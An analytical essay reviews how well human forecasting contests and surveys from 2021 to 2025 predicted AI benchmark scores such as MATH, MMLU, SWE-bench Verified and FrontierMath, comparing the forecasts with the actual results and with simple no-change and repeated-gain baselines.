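*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a contest that Steinhardt's research group set up in August 2021. The group recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. It asked them to predict the record score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025, and offered $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. Two of the four were MATH, a set of competition problems that the group had created, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

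A year later, forecasters on Hypermind and the public forecasting site Metaculus made new forecasts for June 2023, as did Steinhardt. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares these forecasts with the results. The table below adds the crowd median shown on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The last three columns are calculated from the others, and the organisers did not publish them. "Repeated gain" is the error of a rule that adds the previous contest year's gain to the starting score.

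| Record in question | Start | Forecast | Result | Forecast's error | No-change error | Repeated-gain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 43.4 | no gain yet |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 44% | 57.1% | 68% | 10.9 | 24 | no gain yet |
| MATH, June 2023 (Metaculus) | 50.3% | 76.3% | 69.6% | 6.7 | 19.3 | 24.1 |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 68% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 | 18.4 | 5.6 |

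The forecasters beat the no-change rule all four times, even when they were badly wrong. For 2022, there was no recent gain to average, because neither benchmark's best score had risen between its launch and the contest. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, gives those launch scores as about 7% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. For 2023, repeating the last gain was the worst rule on MATH and the best on MMLU. Repeating the gain in log-odds would have predicted 85% on MMLU, about a point too low, but 93% on MATH.

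The forecasting question on the 2022 MATH record closed on 30 June, the same day researchers published a score of 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the crowd would have missed by about 6 points.

Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which may have made some of them look more confident than they were. But this explains little of the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. Their forecast was for the record in 2026, yet it put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile.

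A reader's comment under Steinhardt's post suggests a baseline that would have helped. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction, almost the same jump as on MATH. The reader picked this example with hindsight, but forecasters can look at the first year of many earlier benchmarks even when the new one has no history.

The forecasts for 2023 were better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus was also too high on MATH, although its displayed median may date from later in the year, when the question was easier. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but the question's rules excluded it because it used forbidden training data. If it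 had counted, the crowd's forecast would have been slightly too low.

Later accounts have not distinguished between the two years. Sarma and colleagues write that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress from 2021 to 2023, with results in the far right tail of their forecasts. Steinhardt described only the first year's results that way. In the second year, the description fits Hypermind's MMLU forecast, but not Steinhardt's own forecasts or the crowd's forecast for MATH.

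### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, in which people forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results.

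| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress every time, and the superforecasters did so by more. The expert figures may come from very few people. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

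These probabilities don't give errors in percentage points, but the MATH figures are enough to compare the experts with a no-change forecast. The record was 50.3% when the tournament ended, and Steinhardt gives the experts' median forecast for 2024 as 80%. The result was above 80%, so their median was 29.7 points closer to it than a no-change forecast of 50.3%.

This tournament's organisers did score two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

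But those comparisons combine the AI questions with questions on topics such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Benchmark records in these years fit neither description, so the overall result doesn't show that a no-change forecast would have beaten people on MATH or MMLU. The summary doesn't give separate baseline scores for the benchmarks, and a trend rule would have needed earlier gains to extrapolate from.

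Steinhardt's reviews compare forecasters with each other and with the results, but not with a mechanical rule. Metaculus publishes a "baseline score", which was 7.1 for the crowd on the MATH question. This score measures improvement over a forecast that spreads probability evenly across the allowed range, which is much easier to beat than a no-change forecast.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

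The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open. The last two columns are again calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Median's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
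| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average and the no-change forecast by 30. The margin was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, at about 2 points.

o3 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and the score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Adding the same gains again gives forecasts of 88.4% and 46%, which miss by 7.5 and 5.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, 421 people gave practically the same forecast as this rule. On RE-Bench, the last gain was only 0.01, and repeating it would have missed by 0.51. Epoch AI lists only one starting score each for Cybench and OSWorld, so they have no gain to repeat.

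The rule ignores time, which is a serious weakness here. The 22-point gain on FrontierMath came within about a month of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who extrapolated that monthly rate would have predicted a score above 100% before the summer.

Some respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to level off near 90%, as benchmark scores often do after a quick rise. Pimpale and colleagues had used a statistical method to forecast 87% for January 2026, so judgement and curve-fitting overshot by similar amounts. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty, and so doubted that these had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit found more faults than that, which makes this explanation more likely than Epoch AI thought.

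The forecast for FrontierMath was less precise than it looks. People who answered before o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered after it had a median about 10% above. The combined median of 40% was close partly because these errors cancelled. The starting score of 24% is also doubtful, because it came from OpenAI's own test, while the final result came from Epoch AI's. A no-change forecast based on Epoch AI's highest score for o3, about 18.7%, would have missed by 22 points.

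Two other results measured something slightly different from what people had forecast. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and models that nobody tested might have scored higher.

About 130 to 150 people per benchmark also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average is 81%, close to the 80% target, though the people who gave a range may have been more careful than those who didn't.

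The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from 0.4%, so a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate than the median forecast.

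### The panels of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the April and May 2026 round, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers an earlier round, which asked how the growing use of AI would affect AI research. Some experts believe that AI systems that help improve AI will cause an explosion of capabilities, and the organisers designed the questions to get forecasts about that mechanism.

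The panel's broader questions can be hard to interpret. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out that the organisers had reported some answers as the probabilities of different futures, when the question had asked which of several scenarios would best match reality. Even the best match may be a poor one. The organisers agreed to make the correction. Benchmark scores are less open to this kind of confusion, although people dispute which results count.

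In mid-January, Cotra, who had come third in the survey for 2025, forecast the 50% time horizon on software tasks for 2026. She reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast already looked too low by early March. METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours, so it may be impossible to score such forecasts exactly.

Human forecasters have become a baseline for AI. ForecastBench tests how well language models predict events, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced in 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep changing. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Its objection is still sound, because a human score from 2024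 can show how far models have improved since then, but not whether they would beat people answering the same questions today.

### Several questions, one surprise

One new model can determine the answers to several benchmark questions, so four questions may amount to fewer than four independent tests of a forecaster. GPT-4 set the MMLU record of June 2023, and a version of GPT-4 with further training in mathematics set the MATH record. The announcement of o3 raised the scores on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

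Suppose that the errors on any two of n questions have the same correlation ρ. Their average is then as uncertain as the average of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, four questions count as 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred would count as only 1.7. The 0.6 is an assumption, because a handful of questions is far too few to estimate ρ.

The four AI results in the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives all four results about one chance in 32,000, while the experts' probabilities give about one in 500, a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But if one advance in language models was enough to bring about all four, the chance of the whole set could be as high as that of its least likely result, which is 2.3%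 for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The ratio then falls to less than 4 to 1. The true ratio probably lies between these extremes.

Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem. The 421 people in the survey for 2025 all forecast the same Cybench result, and a single unexpected model could have made nearly all their forecasts too low. The good average coverage of their ranges also comes from five results in one year, not several hundred independent tests.

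### Are people biased against fast progress?

One explanation for the underestimates is that forecasters didn't keep up with recent papers, which they could learn to do. In July 2022, Steinhardt said publicly that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. The actual score was 86.4%. Superforecasters in the tournament at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024. Steinhardt's explanation is that they had missed the new score of 50.3%, and they later raised their forecasts. Keeping up with recent papers would have prevented at least part of these errors.

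General caution about technology is a less likely cause, because the same tournament's participants were far too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The other explanation is that language models improved unexpectedly fast after 2021, and that organisers have counted this one surprise several times, once on each benchmark. Forecasts of progress in other areas have been too optimistic. In Steinhardt's first contest, image classifiers became resistant to deliberately altered pictures more slowly than forecast. According to Planned Obsolescence, machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in game-playing and robotics and underestimated it in language.

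If the bias were stable, a correction learned from one contest should improve forecasts in the next. The actual gain on MMLU in the first contest was 1.8 times the forecast gain. Multiplying the expected gains for 2025 by 1.8 would have cut the error on Cybench from 20 points to about 2. But it would have made the other four forecasts worse, raising the error on FrontierMath from under 1 point to 12 and predicting an impossible 101% on SWE-bench Verified. The two groups of forecasters were very different, so this isn't a fair test of Hypermind's regulars, but it is evidence against a general rule that everyone should expect faster progress than they do.

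Both explanations probably hold for 2021 and 2022, when forecasters overlooked available information and a large surprise followed. By 2025, a group that already expected rapid progress made forecasts that were too low on four benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. Respondents who expected advanced AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than the rest, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

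### What the forecasts are for

A more basic objection is that few people would act differently if they knew the answers to typical AI forecasting questions. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, contrasts these with the questions of someone about to found a company, who could use the success rate of similar companies to decide whether to go ahead. AI forecasting tournaments have included questions such as how many language-processing papers researchers would post online over a decade. Sempere suggests asking instead whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew a grant, though he admits these may be harder to define and score.

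The survey for 2025 somewhat supports his objection. Its respondents forecast benchmark scores quite well but underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half, so even accurate score forecasts may be of limited use to investors or governments.

The main argument for asking people to forecast benchmark scores is that unrecorded expectations can't be checked. Steinhardt believes that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the contest's forecasters in 2021, but he has no registered predictions to prove it. Planned Obsolescence therefore urges researchers to record their predictions in advance, and argues that seriously underestimating the next few years of progress could be dangerous. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would show which kinds of forecaster are reliable and which early results predict later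 ones.

Such tournaments would need to run long enough to include some breaks in the trend. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. About 82% of decades would pass without one, and in each of those a forecaster who always said 0% would have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. The no-change forecast for MATH had the same advantage until June 30, 2022.
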